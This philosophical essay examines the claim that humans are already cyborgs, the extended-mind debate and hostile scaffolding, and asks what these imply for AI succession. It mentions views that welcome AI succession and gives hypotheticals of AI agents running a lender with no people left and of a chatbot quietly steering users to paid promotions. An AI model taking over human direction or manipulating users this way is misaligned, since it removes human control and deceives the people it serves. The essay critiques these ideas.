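# The Claim That Humans Are Already Cyborgs, and What It Implies for AI Succession

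## What the claim says, and the conclusions drawn from it

A cyborg is an organism that functions partly through artificial parts. Elon Musk, founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has said since at least 2016 that people are already cyborgs, because phones and computers now do part of their remembering and calculating. Other people say the same of writing, maps and search engines. Those who apply the claim to artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if humans merged with their machines long ago, then advanced AI is one more step in a process people already live with, rather than a rival or a replacement.

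AI succession is a future in which AI systems take over from humans in directing what happens. It could come by force or by a gradual handover, and people disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. Some cite the claim that humans are already cyborgs as a reason for calm. The strength of this reason depends on what "cyborg" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

### Musk's versions of the claim

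The fullest version of the claim comes from Musk's conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which The Singju Post dates to 7 September 2018. When Rogan asked whether AI would replace humans or merge with them, Musk answered that merging seemed "probably the best" scenario. A little later, in the transcript that Sonix published, he said "You're already a cyborg". He reasoned that a person with a phone can answer almost any question, do any calculation and keep a flawless record of pictures and videos, so the phone is an extension of that person. Musk thought the remaining problem was the slow connection between the two, which is his argument for brain implants.

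Musk has also given other reasons for the claim. He had already told the Code Conference "We're already cyborgs", according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains* (2016). As BGR's *Elon Musk Doesn't Exist* words it, his reason was that everyone has a partial digital version of themselves in their emails and social media. In June 2023 he tweeted that human memory is "overwhelmingly outsourced to computers" and thinking "much less outsourced", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says people are 'already cyborgs' because machines maintain our memory* (2023).

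These grounds support different claims. A phone that supplies a forgotten address plays a part in its owner's thinking, whereas old emails are only a record of a person. In his 2023 remark, Musk also located the existing merger in memory and left most of the thinking with humans, a limit that people who repeat the claim tend to leave out. Advanced AI would take over the thinking, so the phone is a weaker precedent for AI than the slogan suggests.

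### A word from spaceflight

Manfred Clynes, an engineer and neuroscientist, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, coined the word "cyborg". It is short for "cybernetic organism", and cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Their paper *Cyborgs and Space* (1960) proposed altering the astronaut's body to suit space instead of enclosing it in an earthlike environment. They compared an astronaut in a cabin full of air to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land.

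The most concrete device Clynes and Kline described was a capsule under the skin that slowly releases a drug. Researchers had already implanted such capsules in rats, and some could deliver 0.01 ml a day for 200 days. Clynes and Kline wanted to connect the capsule to a blood pressure sensor. The device would compare the sensor's reading with a reference value chosen for conditions in space, and use the difference to control the release of a drug that raises or lowers the pressure. All this had to happen without the astronaut's attention. They defined the cyborg as an extended system "functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously", where homeostatic means that it keeps the body's internal state steady.

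An astronaut who had to keep checking equipment merely to stay alive would become, in their phrase, "a slave to the machine". Automatic regulation of the body would leave him free to explore, create, think and feel. Unlike the cyborg of 1960, Musk's phone user hands over mental work rather than bodily regulation, and does so through a device he has to keep looking at.

One proposal in Clynes and Kline's founding paper comes closer to present worries, because it would let someone else control a device inside a person's body. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might deny being ill and refuse medication, so Clynes and Kline wanted a companion, or a controller on Earth, to be able to trigger the dose.

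In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, took the word "cyborg" from physiology into politics. She called the essay an attempt at an "ironic political myth" and declared that by the late twentieth century everyone was a hybrid of machine and organism. She wanted to unsettle the divisions between human and animal and between organism and machine. She saw both danger and promise in the cyborg, describing one cyborg world as a final grid of control over the planet and another in which people do not fear their kinship with animals and machines. Cyborgs, she wrote, are the offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, but she found hope in the idea that illegitimate offspring are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins".

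The philosopher Andy Clark gave "cyborg" its everyday sense in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), where he argued that human brains are built to make tools part of their thinking. Scholars have since added more terms. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* (Prahl and Li, 2025) collected 60 definitions of AI, automation and human–machine systems and scored each for who leads, how tightly the parts connect and how favourable the wording is. Loose connections appeared in both a group of machine-led definitions and a group of human-centred ones. The scores describe how academics use words and rest on two coders' reading of short texts, but they suggest that how closely a human and a machine are connected does not always show which one is in charge.

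### Three senses of the word

A pacemaker makes someone a cyborg in the implanted sense. It sits in the chest, senses the heartbeat and sends an electrical pulse when the rhythm falters, all without the patient's attention, which makes it much like the 1960 design. It takes no part in remembering or reasoning, so part of the patient's body is artificial but no part of the mind is.

A phone is outside the body. But someone who keeps every appointment and route in one, and consults it as readily as other people consult their memory, may be a cyborg in the cognitively extended sense, meaning that the phone is literally part of that person's mind. Philosophers disagree about this and usually discuss it through the example of Otto, an imagined man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook.

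The electricity grid is an example of mere dependence. A city without power soon loses its water pumps, refrigeration and payment systems, and most residents could go without a phone for longer than without those. Yet hardly anyone would call the grid part of a resident's body or mind. People who rely on the grid are cyborgs only in the merely dependent sense, and the word adds little, since humans depend in the same way on wheat farmers and rain.

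"Everyone is already a cyborg" is therefore true of nearly everybody in rich countries if it means that they depend on technology, contested if it means that their minds extend into their devices, and false of most people if it means that they have implants. Much of the everyday evidence for the claim, such as panic over a lost phone or helplessness without a map application, shows only dependence. Dependence is also a poor reason for calm, since a country that depends on a hostile neighbour for gas gives that neighbour power over it.

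### The argument, step by step

Musk does not set his view out as a formal argument, and few people who repeat the claim do. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Humans already include their tools. Thought experiments about notebooks and phones test this step, as does the history of writing, calculators and smartphones. Cases in which a tool serves someone other than its user test how far the inclusion reaches.
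2. Advanced AI is another such tool. Controlled experiments test this by taking away the machine, or the person, and measuring how well the other does alone. Observation of people at work with AI systems tests it outside the laboratory, and research on brain implants tests whether a closer connection could make it true later.
3. So a future run by AI is a continuation of us. Experiments cannot settle this step, because it turns on what counts as our survival and on what about us is worth continuing.

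"Tool" has to keep one meaning throughout the argument. If step 1 means only that humans depend on their tools, it is true, but it makes AI no more a part of us than the power grid is. The argument works only if "tool" is meant in the cognitively extended sense, which is contested.

Even if both premises hold in that sense, the conclusion does not follow. If a tool is part of a person, then taking away the rest of the person leaves only the tool. A pacemaker can keep sending pulses after its owner has died, but nobody thinks the owner has survived. To reach step 3, the argument needs a further premise that the remaining part preserves whatever mattered about the whole.

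People who find succession acceptable often put descent in that place. They argue that AI comes from us, learned from what we wrote, and so continues us as children continue their parents. Musk said something close to this to Rogan. In The Singju Post's transcript, he calls humans the "biological bootloader" for AI (a bootloader is the small program that starts a larger one) and describes AI as in large part our id, or primal drives, "writ large". But descending from something is different from being part of it. Children continue their parents without having been their tools. If descent is what makes a future with AI in charge a continuation of us, the argument doesn't need steps 1 and 2, and someone could accept it while denying that anybody is a cyborg in any sense.

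### Agents and goals

Step 2 faces a difficulty that notebooks and calculators never raised, because many AI systems are now agents. An agent takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal, which here means an outcome it keeps steering towards when circumstances change. Having a goal in this sense doesn't imply consciousness. AI agents act through software tools such as a web browser or a command line. A calculator returns a result and stops, whereas a coding agent whose program fails a test can read the error, rewrite the program and try again until the test passes.

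By this definition the blood-pressure loop of 1960 also has a goal, so steering alone does not distinguish AI from older tools. The difference is how much people decide beforehand. Someone sets the loop's reference value, and the loop can only adjust a dose. The user of an AI agent may supply a sentence or two, and the agent then chooses the intermediate aims and the means, many of which the user never sees.

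By late 2026 such systems could carry out long pieces of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers 16 hours the limit of what its tests can measure reliably. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work and setting the research priorities. Much of the remaining case for calling the system a tool rests on that human control.

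### Three conclusions

People draw three conclusions from the cyborg claim, and often slide from one to another.

The most modest conclusion is that no sharp line separates human from machine. Haraway and Clark both hold this view. It allows for clear cases on either side, just as noon and midnight are distinct even though dusk falls between them. Someone who accepts it can still think that a data centre running without people is not a human being, and that it would be a disaster if it ran the world.

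Musk concludes that humans should merge with AI to stay safe. *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?* (Singer and Sagan, 2017) describes him as believing that humans must enhance their intelligence and memory or be eliminated by their own inventions. According to *Merging with AI*, Musk Wiki's compilation of his interviews, he told Y Combinator in 2016 that after a merger nobody would need to fear a dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also argued for a merger in a 2017 essay.

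Musk supports this with a layered picture of the brain. The cortex, which does the reasoning, mostly serves the limbic system, which he treats as the seat of primitive drives, and an AI layer on top could serve both in the same way. Many neuroscientists think this picture is too simple. A cleverer part can still work for a less clever one, but the argument depends on whether AI would do so. The cortex and limbic system develop and die in the same body, while the AI layer would come from a company with its own interests. Musk grants that the arrangement could fail, telling Rogan that the connection must be good enough that the AI "doesn't de facto separate". So by his own account, people who are cyborgs only because they have phones are not yet protected. His argument also requires humans to keep supplying the aims. In the 2024 interview excerpted in Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*,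 he suggested that humans could offer a superintelligence "a source of will".

The most radical conclusion is that succession would be no loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to it in *Mind Children* (1988), which presents future machines as humanity's descendants, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued in talks that people should welcome succession and prepare for it. Musk does not share this view. Digital Trends reported his fear that humans could become something like pets to a superintelligence, and he argues for merging on the assumption that being left behind would be bad.

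Clark is the main philosopher behind the view that no sharp line separates human from machine. People sometimes cite him in support of the other two conclusions too, but his account does not support them. He writes about living people whose brains and bodies work together with notebooks, phones and other aids, and in all his standard cases the aid extends a person's memory or reasoning. His account doesn't apply once there is no person to extend, so someone can accept everything he says about notebooks and still regard AI succession as the end of the beings he was writing about.

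## The extended-mind argument: when a tool counts as part of a mind

Clark's case for the cognitively extended sense of "cyborg" goes back to *The Extended Mind* (1998), an article he wrote with fellow philosopher David Chalmers. They argued that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in that person's thinking, a claim called the extended mind thesis. They listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the thesis, with Clark first.

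### From Tetris to the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers start with a person at a screen who has to judge whether a geometric shape would fit into a socket. The person might rotate the shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. In some future, the person might also be able to choose between unaided imagination and a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer would.

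Rotating a shape in imagination is plainly thinking, and Clark and Chalmers expect readers to agree that using the implant is thinking too. But the button carries out the same computation as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. An opponent can't appeal to that difference, because the two sides disagree about whether the mind stops at the skull. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark adds the example of a Martian born with fast-rotation machinery in its head, and he thinks nobody would hesitate to call its rotations mental.

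The button is a real one from the computer game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio worked out that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not just to put it in position. They call this an epistemic action, meaning a change to the world that makes thinking easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because the aim is just to fill the hole.

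Clark and Chalmers drew the parity principle from these cases. It holds that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. The principle is a rule of thumb for setting aside prejudice about where thinking happens. It does not define thinking, and relies on readers to recognise thinking inside a head.

Clark and Chalmers use "coupling" for a two-way link in which a person and an object govern behaviour together. Removing the object lowers performance, just as losing part of the brain would. Tools, unlike brains, can be left behind, but Clark and Chalmers argue that reliability is what matters. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt has it whenever he needs it, and brains also fail at times, as in sleep or drunkenness.

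### Inga's memory and Otto's notebook

The article's second argument is about beliefs, which have more to do with who somebody is than a problem-solving step like rotating a shape does.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Philosophers call a belief that a person holds without currently thinking about it a standing belief, and one that the person is thinking about an occurrent belief. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also believed the museum was there before he looked, because the notebook entry did for him what memory did for Inga.

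They then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. If his standing belief differs from Otto's while their brains are the same, the belief is not wholly in the head.

Many readers object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks it up. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He replies that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting her memory. He argues that Otto uses his notebook as automatically as she uses her memory, so the extra step complicates the explanation without improving it.

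Clark and Chalmers also argued that other differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory don't disqualify the notebook. Somebody could steal it, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read it in the shower or in the dark, just as Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. Otto has to look at a page, but the robot in *The Terminator* also recalls information by seeing it displayed, and that information is still part of his memory. They concluded that Otto himself is "a coupling of biological organism and external resources". Interfering with someone's surroundings might therefore sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

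### The four conditions and the problem of bloat

Clark and Chalmers did not think that every notebook qualifies. They named four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. Constant use: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it holds something relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic trust: he accepts what he finds there without checking it.
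4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers doubted that a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, since people may acquire beliefs without noticing, for example through subliminal perception. They also accepted that some cases would have no clear answer. They thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Such users are much more common now than they were in 1998.

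When Clark restated the criteria in *Memento's Revenge*, he listed only constant use, easy access and automatic trust. He thought a book in his home library would not qualify, and neither would Google on a phone, because people do not automatically trust search results.

Without the past-endorsement condition, though, the theory can count too much as part of the mind, a problem that critics call cognitive bloat. Someone who always carries a reliable telephone directory and trusts it completely would count as believing every number in it, including thousands she has never looked up. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* (Piredda and Di Francesco, 2020) describes the dilemma this creates. Keeping the condition prevents bloat, but it breaks with parity by holding Otto to a stricter standard than Inga, whose beliefs need no such endorsement. The philosopher Robert Rupert also pointed out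 that conscious endorsement happens inside the head, so the condition gives the inner person a special status after all.

Piredda and Di Francesco replace the criterion of past endorsement with transparency, which means that the user stops noticing the tool, as a skilled carpenter attends to the nail and stops noticing the hammer. They would count an efficient electronic phone book as part of its owner's mind once the owner no longer notices using it. They exclude web pages because hardly anyone accepts whatever a search returns. Their test explains why a familiar tool can feel like part of oneself. But designers can make a product transparent on purpose, and on this view a company that did so would be making its product part of its customers' minds.

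### Is being connected to a mind enough?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole approach rests on a mistake. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer they give on Clark's behalf is that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", concluding that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Nerves interact closely with the muscles they cause to contract, but they are not part of those muscles.

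Adams and Aizawa argue that deciding what belongs to a mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose two marks. The first is that cognitive processes involve non-derived content, which does not depend on convention. A thought about a tree has such content, while a white flag means surrender only because people agreed that it would. The second is that cognitive processes follow their own causal patterns. People remember the first and last items of a list best, for example, and nothing similar holds across notebooks, photo albums and tattoos. Adams and Aizawa claim only that human minds do not in fact extend into such tools, and accept that the minds of other creatures could extend.

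Clark answers by imagining another Martian, which stores images of printed words in its head and reads them later. Printed words have their meaning by convention, yet most people would count the stored images as part of the Martian's memory. He concludes that a mind can have parts whose content is conventional, provided that they feed into states whose content is not conventional. He thinks that the processes inside the head also follow varied causal patterns, and that only research can show whether one science could cover both brains and tools.

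He also denies that the notebook on its own is a cognitive system, any more than a single neuron is. This weakens the joke about the pencil, since nobody claims that Otto's notebook thinks. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred) and Maher likewise deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. They seem right about the Otto case, where the entry counts because of the job it does and not merely because Otto keeps it close. The slogan about phones is more vulnerable. Anyone who argues that a phone is part of its owner because it is always in the owner's pocket does commit the fallacy.

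In a separate reply to Adams and Aizawa, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark proposes his own criterion, that a process is cognitive if it supports intelligent behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to count AI as part of us. Otto's notebook supports no intelligent behaviour without him, but an AI agent that repairs a program while its user sleeps arguably behaves intelligently on its own. By Clark's criterion, such an agent has some claim to be a cognitive system in its own right.

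### The embedded view

Rupert defends the embedded view, on which tools help and shape thinking but remain outside the mind. Defenders of this view accept nearly all the facts that Clark and Chalmers rely on. They agree that Otto depends on his notebook and would have walked to a different street if he had written down a different one, but they don't think this requires redrawing the boundary of the mind.

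Both sides claim that their view is simpler. Clark and Chalmers say it takes fewer steps to explain why Otto walks to 53rd Street if he already believes that the museum is there. Defenders of the embedded view say psychology can continue to treat people and their tools as separate. Both are right, but the Otto case can't decide which kind of simplicity matters more.

Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind makes little difference in ordinary life, since stealing it is cruel either way. The question matters more in an argument about succession, because on the embedded view AI is never part of a person, however much that person relies on it.

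### Gertler's demon and Sterelny's contested space

In *The Narrow Mind*, the philosopher Brie Gertler accepts the parallel between Otto and Inga, agreeing that the notebook is as much a part of Otto's mind as his standing beliefs are. But she concludes that, strictly speaking, neither is part of his mind, which includes only occurrent states such as present thoughts and sensations. The notebook affects what Otto does only by giving him an occurrent belief. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk the same way as Otto.

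She also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin brother Ingo, who has Alzheimer's disease too. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. The brothers would then literally share the same beliefs, and neither would know his own beliefs in a way the other couldn't. Clark sees less of a problem here. If science one day let somebody tap into another person's memories, he argues, those memories would still belong to the other person.

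Gertler's hardest case is Elsa, whose thoughts an evil demon controls. The demon is always at work, Elsa needs no effort to receive the beliefs he gives her, and she can't help accepting them. He even meets the condition of past endorsement, because Elsa once thought he was virtuous and let him decide what she would believe. So he meets all four conditions and would count as part of her mind. Yet if Elsa wondered whether a demon was controlling her, she would be wondering about something outside herself.

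Clark and Chalmers rejected the idea that only occurrent states are mental because it would "shrink the self into a mere bundle of occurrent states" with little to connect them over time. Gertler replies that a shared origin can connect them, as a factory connects the cars it makes without being one of them. Readers who find her view too austere still have to answer the Elsa case. The four conditions cover how smoothly and trustingly a person takes in what a source provides, but not who controls the source or what it is for.

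Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, worries about the same gap. As Clark reports his objection, notebooks and other aids sit in a "common and often contested" space where other people can tamper with them, while a brain's parts have evolved to cooperate. Animals and people are therefore somewhat suspicious of what they perceive. Clark replies that they often aren't. Stage magic works because the brain treats the visible scene as a stable store of information and rarely checks it. When a person isn't on guard, an outside channel works like an internal one. But if Otto noticed someone altering his notebook and grew cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

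That reply saves the Otto case, but it makes Otto's attitude decisive. A notebook that someone alters without his noticing remains part of his mind, while one that he wrongly suspects does not. Because the test can count a manipulated tool as part of the mind, later writers have studied hostile scaffolding, which is external support for thinking that exploits its user.

Sterelny treats cases like Otto's as the extreme end of a much wider range of environmental support, though he does not call the extended mind thesis false. Humans fill their surroundings with maps, signs, schools and expert neighbours, and share most of this support with many other people. Actors in Shakespeare's company learned their roles with help from the stage and from one another, but nobody supposes that they were parts of one another's minds. An AI model that serves millions of people looks more like this shared support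 than like a notebook that one man fills for himself.

### From sameness to complementary roles

In several of these replies Clark concedes that notebooks and biological memory work differently, and later defenders made use of the differences. Piredda and Di Francesco describe a second wave of work on the extended mind, by Richard Menary and John Sutton among others, that replaces parity with integration and complementary roles. Clark and Chalmers had already sketched the idea, writing that children's brains develop in ways that complement the tools around them and that language complements inner states rather than mirroring them.

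On this account, a tool extends the mind because it does what the brain does badly. Writing down the figures in a long multiplication preserves numbers that tend to slip from memory. In Clark's example, an experimenter can give a witness to a car accident a false memory of the car's colour, but the same trick would not change a note that Otto made at the time. The account relies on these differences between tools and brains, so it is no objection that notebooks lack the quirks of human memory.

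Parity at least supplied a rough test. Complementary roles alone are not enough, since a lawyer and a client play complementary roles without sharing a mind. Defenders add that the parts must be integrated, with each feeding into what the other does next. Integration comes in degrees and requires both sides to contribute. A philosopher who works out her ideas by writing and rewriting them meets this requirement, but someone who asks an AI system for a finished report and forwards it unread contributes little beyond the request. So this defence of the extended mind gets weaker as the machine does more of the thinking.

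### Whose beliefs are they?

If Otto's notebook holds a belief, the belief could be Otto's, with the notebook helping to make up his mental states much as parts of Inga's brain make up hers. Or it could belong to a larger system made up of Otto and the notebook, in which case Otto himself may lack it. Clark and Chalmers mostly write as if the belief is Otto's, though their remark that Otto is a coupling of organism and resources suggests that it belongs to the larger system.

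There are good reasons to prefer the larger-system reading. A notebook doesn't cure Alzheimer's disease, so Otto still has a poor memory even if the combination of man and notebook has a good one. Aizawa describes a student who copies a chemistry textbook onto cards and consults them in the exam. It seems wrong to say that the student knows the chemistry, and less wrong to say that the student and the cards know it together. The larger-system reading also avoids bloat, because the owner of the telephone directory no longer has to believe thousands of numbers herself. Groups are a familiar model, since a ship's navigation team can know the ship's position although each sailor does only part of the work. Ongaro, Hardman and Deschenaux (2022), in *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central*, argue that extension to other people in shared tasks comes before extension to tools.

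A larger system's beliefs and aims may differ from those of its human members. On the one-person reading, the tool's contribution has to work as part of a particular person's own memory or reasoning, whereas on the larger-system reading the person is a component of the system. Musk's remark that "we are the AI, collectively" makes sense only on the larger-system reading, since no single human is the AI, and such a collective can do things that none of its members decided to do.

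A lender could have AI agents score applicants, set terms and write letters, while a few employees approve the results in batches. A rejected applicant would read "We are unable to offer you a loan," although no employee had formed any view of her. If the lender then automated the approvals too and the employees left, the letters would still begin with "we".

Somebody might answer that a mind needs a person in charge. The philosopher Keith Butler made a similar objection to the original argument, saying that the brain always makes the final decision and the notebook never does. Clark replied that if the frontal lobes made the final decisions, the same test would exclude the rest of the brain from the mind. Long-term memory makes no decisions but is still part of the mind, and perhaps no single part of the brain makes the final decision. This is a convincing defence of Otto's notebook. But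 Clark has given up control as a test of what belongs to a mind, and without that test nothing in the larger-system reading requires a human to direct the system.

Adams and Maher, building on the philosopher John Haugeland, suggest instead that thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its semantic activity, roughly what it does with meanings, such as making claims. A lender whose staff read the letters, answer for the mistakes and correct them comes closer to meeting this requirement than one where nobody does. But an AI system that learned to answer for its own claims could also meet it, so the larger system could still count as thinking without any people in it.

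### Testing a chatbot with memory

A chatbot with memory is a harder case than a notebook because it composes new text as well as keeping records. Such chatbots typically save short notes from earlier conversations and pass some of them to the language model with each new question. Suppose a user called Nora consults one all day. In March she told it that she is allergic to penicillin, and it saved the fact. Today she asks whether to accept a job offer, and it writes her a page of advice.

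| Condition | The saved note about penicillin | The new advice about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met if she rarely acts on her medical history without asking | Met if she rarely makes such decisions without asking |
| Easy access | Mostly met, though the system selects which notes to use | Mostly met, though the answer may change with her wording |
| Automatic trust | Met if she accepts it without checking | Met only if she does not weigh the advice herself |
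| Past endorsement | Met, because she supplied the fact | Not met, because the text did not exist until she asked |

The saved note meets the criteria nearly as well as Otto's notebook, and someone who accepts the extended mind thesis should probably count it as one of Nora's beliefs. A note that the system inferred, for instance that she worries about money, is different because she never endorsed it and may not know it exists.

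The advice fails in a deeper way than the telephone directory did. Clark and Chalmers's argument depends on Otto believing the address before he opens the notebook. The directory contained each number before anyone looked it up, but there was no advice for Nora to believe before she asked. A defender could reply that biological memory also largely rebuilds the past, as Clark accepts, and that the model was already disposed to give this advice. But the model got that disposition from training in which Nora had no part, and it has the same disposition towards every other user. If she asked the same question twice, she might get conflicting advice, and we couldn't say which she had believed all along.

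If past endorsement is unnecessary, as Clark and Chalmers suspected, the chatbot's advice can count as Nora's from the moment she reads it, provided she has stopped checking what it tells her. The chatbot would then be part of her mind, but not part of the mind of a more careful user who compares its advice with what her friends think. A defender might say that Nora endorsed the advice beforehand, when she decided to trust the chatbot in general, but Elsa gave the demon the same kind of blanket approval.

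The thesis fits better when Nora goes back and forth with the chatbot, trying an argument, reading the reply and changing her mind. This resembles turning a Tetris shape to see whether it fits, and the claim then concerns a process of thinking rather than a stored belief. The page of job advice looks more like another person's word. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a partner or an accountant could hold some of one's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance. But a client who believes whatever her accountant tells her is still dealing with someone else, who may have other interests.

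### What thought experiments can establish

The Otto case shows that anyone who holds that Inga believed the address before she recalled it needs some reason, other than location, for denying the same of Otto. It can't force anyone to accept that Inga had this belief, and Gertler rejects that claim. *Minds, materials and metaphors* (2024) quotes Clark's description of the parity principle as a judgement made behind a "veil of metabolic ignorance", that is, without regard to whether living tissue carries out the process. The paper also sets out a fictionalist alternative, which the Otto case alone can't rule out, on which people can usefully talk as if the notebook held Otto's beliefs without taking this to be literally true.

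The argument relies on readers' intuitions about the Otto and Inga story, and little is known about how widely people share them. Yüksel (2025), in *Reviewing the Extended Mind Theory*, proposes testing the story on ordinary people in different cultures and social classes, but leaves this to future research. Yüksel also suggests that people who grew up with smartphones might find the thesis more natural for that reason alone. A survey could show how people use the word "belief", but not whether they are right to use it that way. Clark admits that he doesn't know how to argue further with someone whose intuitions differ from his.

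Otto's notebook was imaginary, so Clark and Chalmers could also decide what it was like. It contained what Otto had written in it, stayed the same between readings and served only him. We can't find out whether a particular phone or chatbot is like that by imagining it.

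## When the external part serves other goals

Otto's notebook served only Otto, but most devices people now rely on come from companies that profit from how people use them, and AI agents pursue goals. Several philosophers have therefore asked what happens to extended thinking when the external part serves someone else's goals.

### Hostile scaffolding

Psychologists and philosophers use "scaffolding" for outside support that makes a mental task easier, such as a calendar or a teacher's hints. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett define it as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task, whether or not it makes the task easier. Scaffolding is benign if it serves the interests of the person attempting the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests while serving another agent's.

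A calendar that wastes more time than it saves harms its user, but it isn't hostile, because nobody gains from the harm. Timms and Spurrett also require the beneficiary to be "in the loop", which means having some influence over where the tool is placed or how it works. Gaining by luck is not enough. They imagine someone so captivated by a time-management tool that a competitor gets ahead. The tool would be hostile only if the competitor had recommended it in the hope of that result.

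The same object can be benign for one task and hostile for another. In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett imagines a community that lives by raiding wrecked ships and distributes navigation charts that are accurate everywhere except near its own rocks. A captain who had used such a chart for years would have good reason to trust it.

Timms and Spurrett say they are writing about support for thinking, not the boundaries of minds. Someone who thinks tools stay outside the mind (the embedded view) can therefore accept most of their argument.

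### The gambling machine

Timms and Spurrett's main example is the electronic gambling machine. Many gamblers play for fun and expect to lose, so Timms and Spurrett do not assume that every player wants to come out ahead. They focus on whether to continue playing, a decision every player faces repeatedly. The interests of player and casino diverge on this decision, because a player who stops playing also stops losing.

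Players of early mechanical slot machines had reliable evidence for this decision. The Liberty Bell of 1899 had three reels with five symbols each, and anyone who watched long enough could estimate the odds. In later machines, a random number generator determines the result, and the spinning reels only display it. A 1984 patent by Inge Telnaes describes a technique now called virtual reel mapping. The generator chooses from many more positions than the reel shows, and the designer assigns a disproportionate number of them to blanks and low-paying symbols.

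Suppose each of three reels shows 22 positions, one of which is the jackpot symbol. A player judging by appearances would put the chance of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 22 × 22 × 22, or about 1 in 10,600. If the generator actually chooses from 64 positions per reel, and only one of them produces the jackpot symbol, the chance is 1 in 262,144, about 25 times smaller. The designer can also assign 12 of the 64 positions to the two blanks next to the jackpot symbol. On each reel, the symbol will then stop just above or below the winning line in about 19% of spins, compared with 9% on a reel whose 22 positions are equally likely.

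Telnaes observed that players rightly saw slot machines with more or larger reels as worse bets. He wanted a machine that players "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it really had. Other designers imitated the feel of a mechanism, for example by adding buttons that stopped the reels without affecting the result. Gamblers who had these buttons played for significantly longer. Timms and Spurrett think such details matter because they encourage players to reason about the display as if it were a physical machine. That reasoning would be sound for a real one. Researchers disagree about whether near misses keep people playing, but the display misrepresents the odds either way.

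Casinos also study individual players, recording every bet, the speed of play, the timing of breaks, and purchases of food and drink. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that used a player's history to estimate how much that player could lose and still keep playing. Shortly before the predicted "pain point", the system sent an employee called a Luck Ambassador with a voucher. Players disliked the interruptions, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as credits added directly to the machine.

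Gambling is an unusually clear case because the patents and business plans record what the designers intended. For most products, outsiders have no such record and must infer from a product's effects whether anyone meant to exploit its users.

### Why deeper reliance gives more room for exploitation

Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding shallow when it works mainly as a cue or label, like a jacket hung on a door handle as a reminder to dress smartly. They call it deep when a significant part of the processing happens outside the user's head. A month planner, for example, lets someone find two free days in a row at a glance, which a bag of paper slips recording the same appointments would not. Gambling machines and player tracking are also deep scaffolding, but they serve the casino's goals.

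Spurrett uses biology to explain the danger of depth. Clark has often compared a person's mental tools to a spider's web, which the biologist Richard Dawkins used as an example of a trait that extends beyond an animal's body. Spurrett replies that Dawkins wrote far more about parasites. A cuckoo chick, for instance, pushes the other eggs out of a reed warbler's nest, then makes begging calls that may sound like several chicks to get the warbler to feed it.

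Dawkins considered two ways to manipulate an animal, deceiving its senses and acting inside its body as a drug does. If some of an animal's thinking happens outside its body, a manipulator can also interfere with that part. Spurrett imagines a reed warbler that leaves a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day when there are three. A cuckoo chick could get extra meals by throwing a marker out. Some real jumping spiders do something similar when they hunt other spiders, vibrating a web in different ways to make small spiders attack and larger ones come and look.

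The more work the external part does, the more steps there are at which someone can change the result. If someone alters the address in Otto's notebook, he arrives at the wrong street and soon finds out. A chatbot that selects a few hotels, ranks them and explains the ranking could favour a hotel that paid for promotion at any of these steps and still give a reasonable answer. The traveller would be satisfied enough with the hotel and never learn which others the chatbot had left out.

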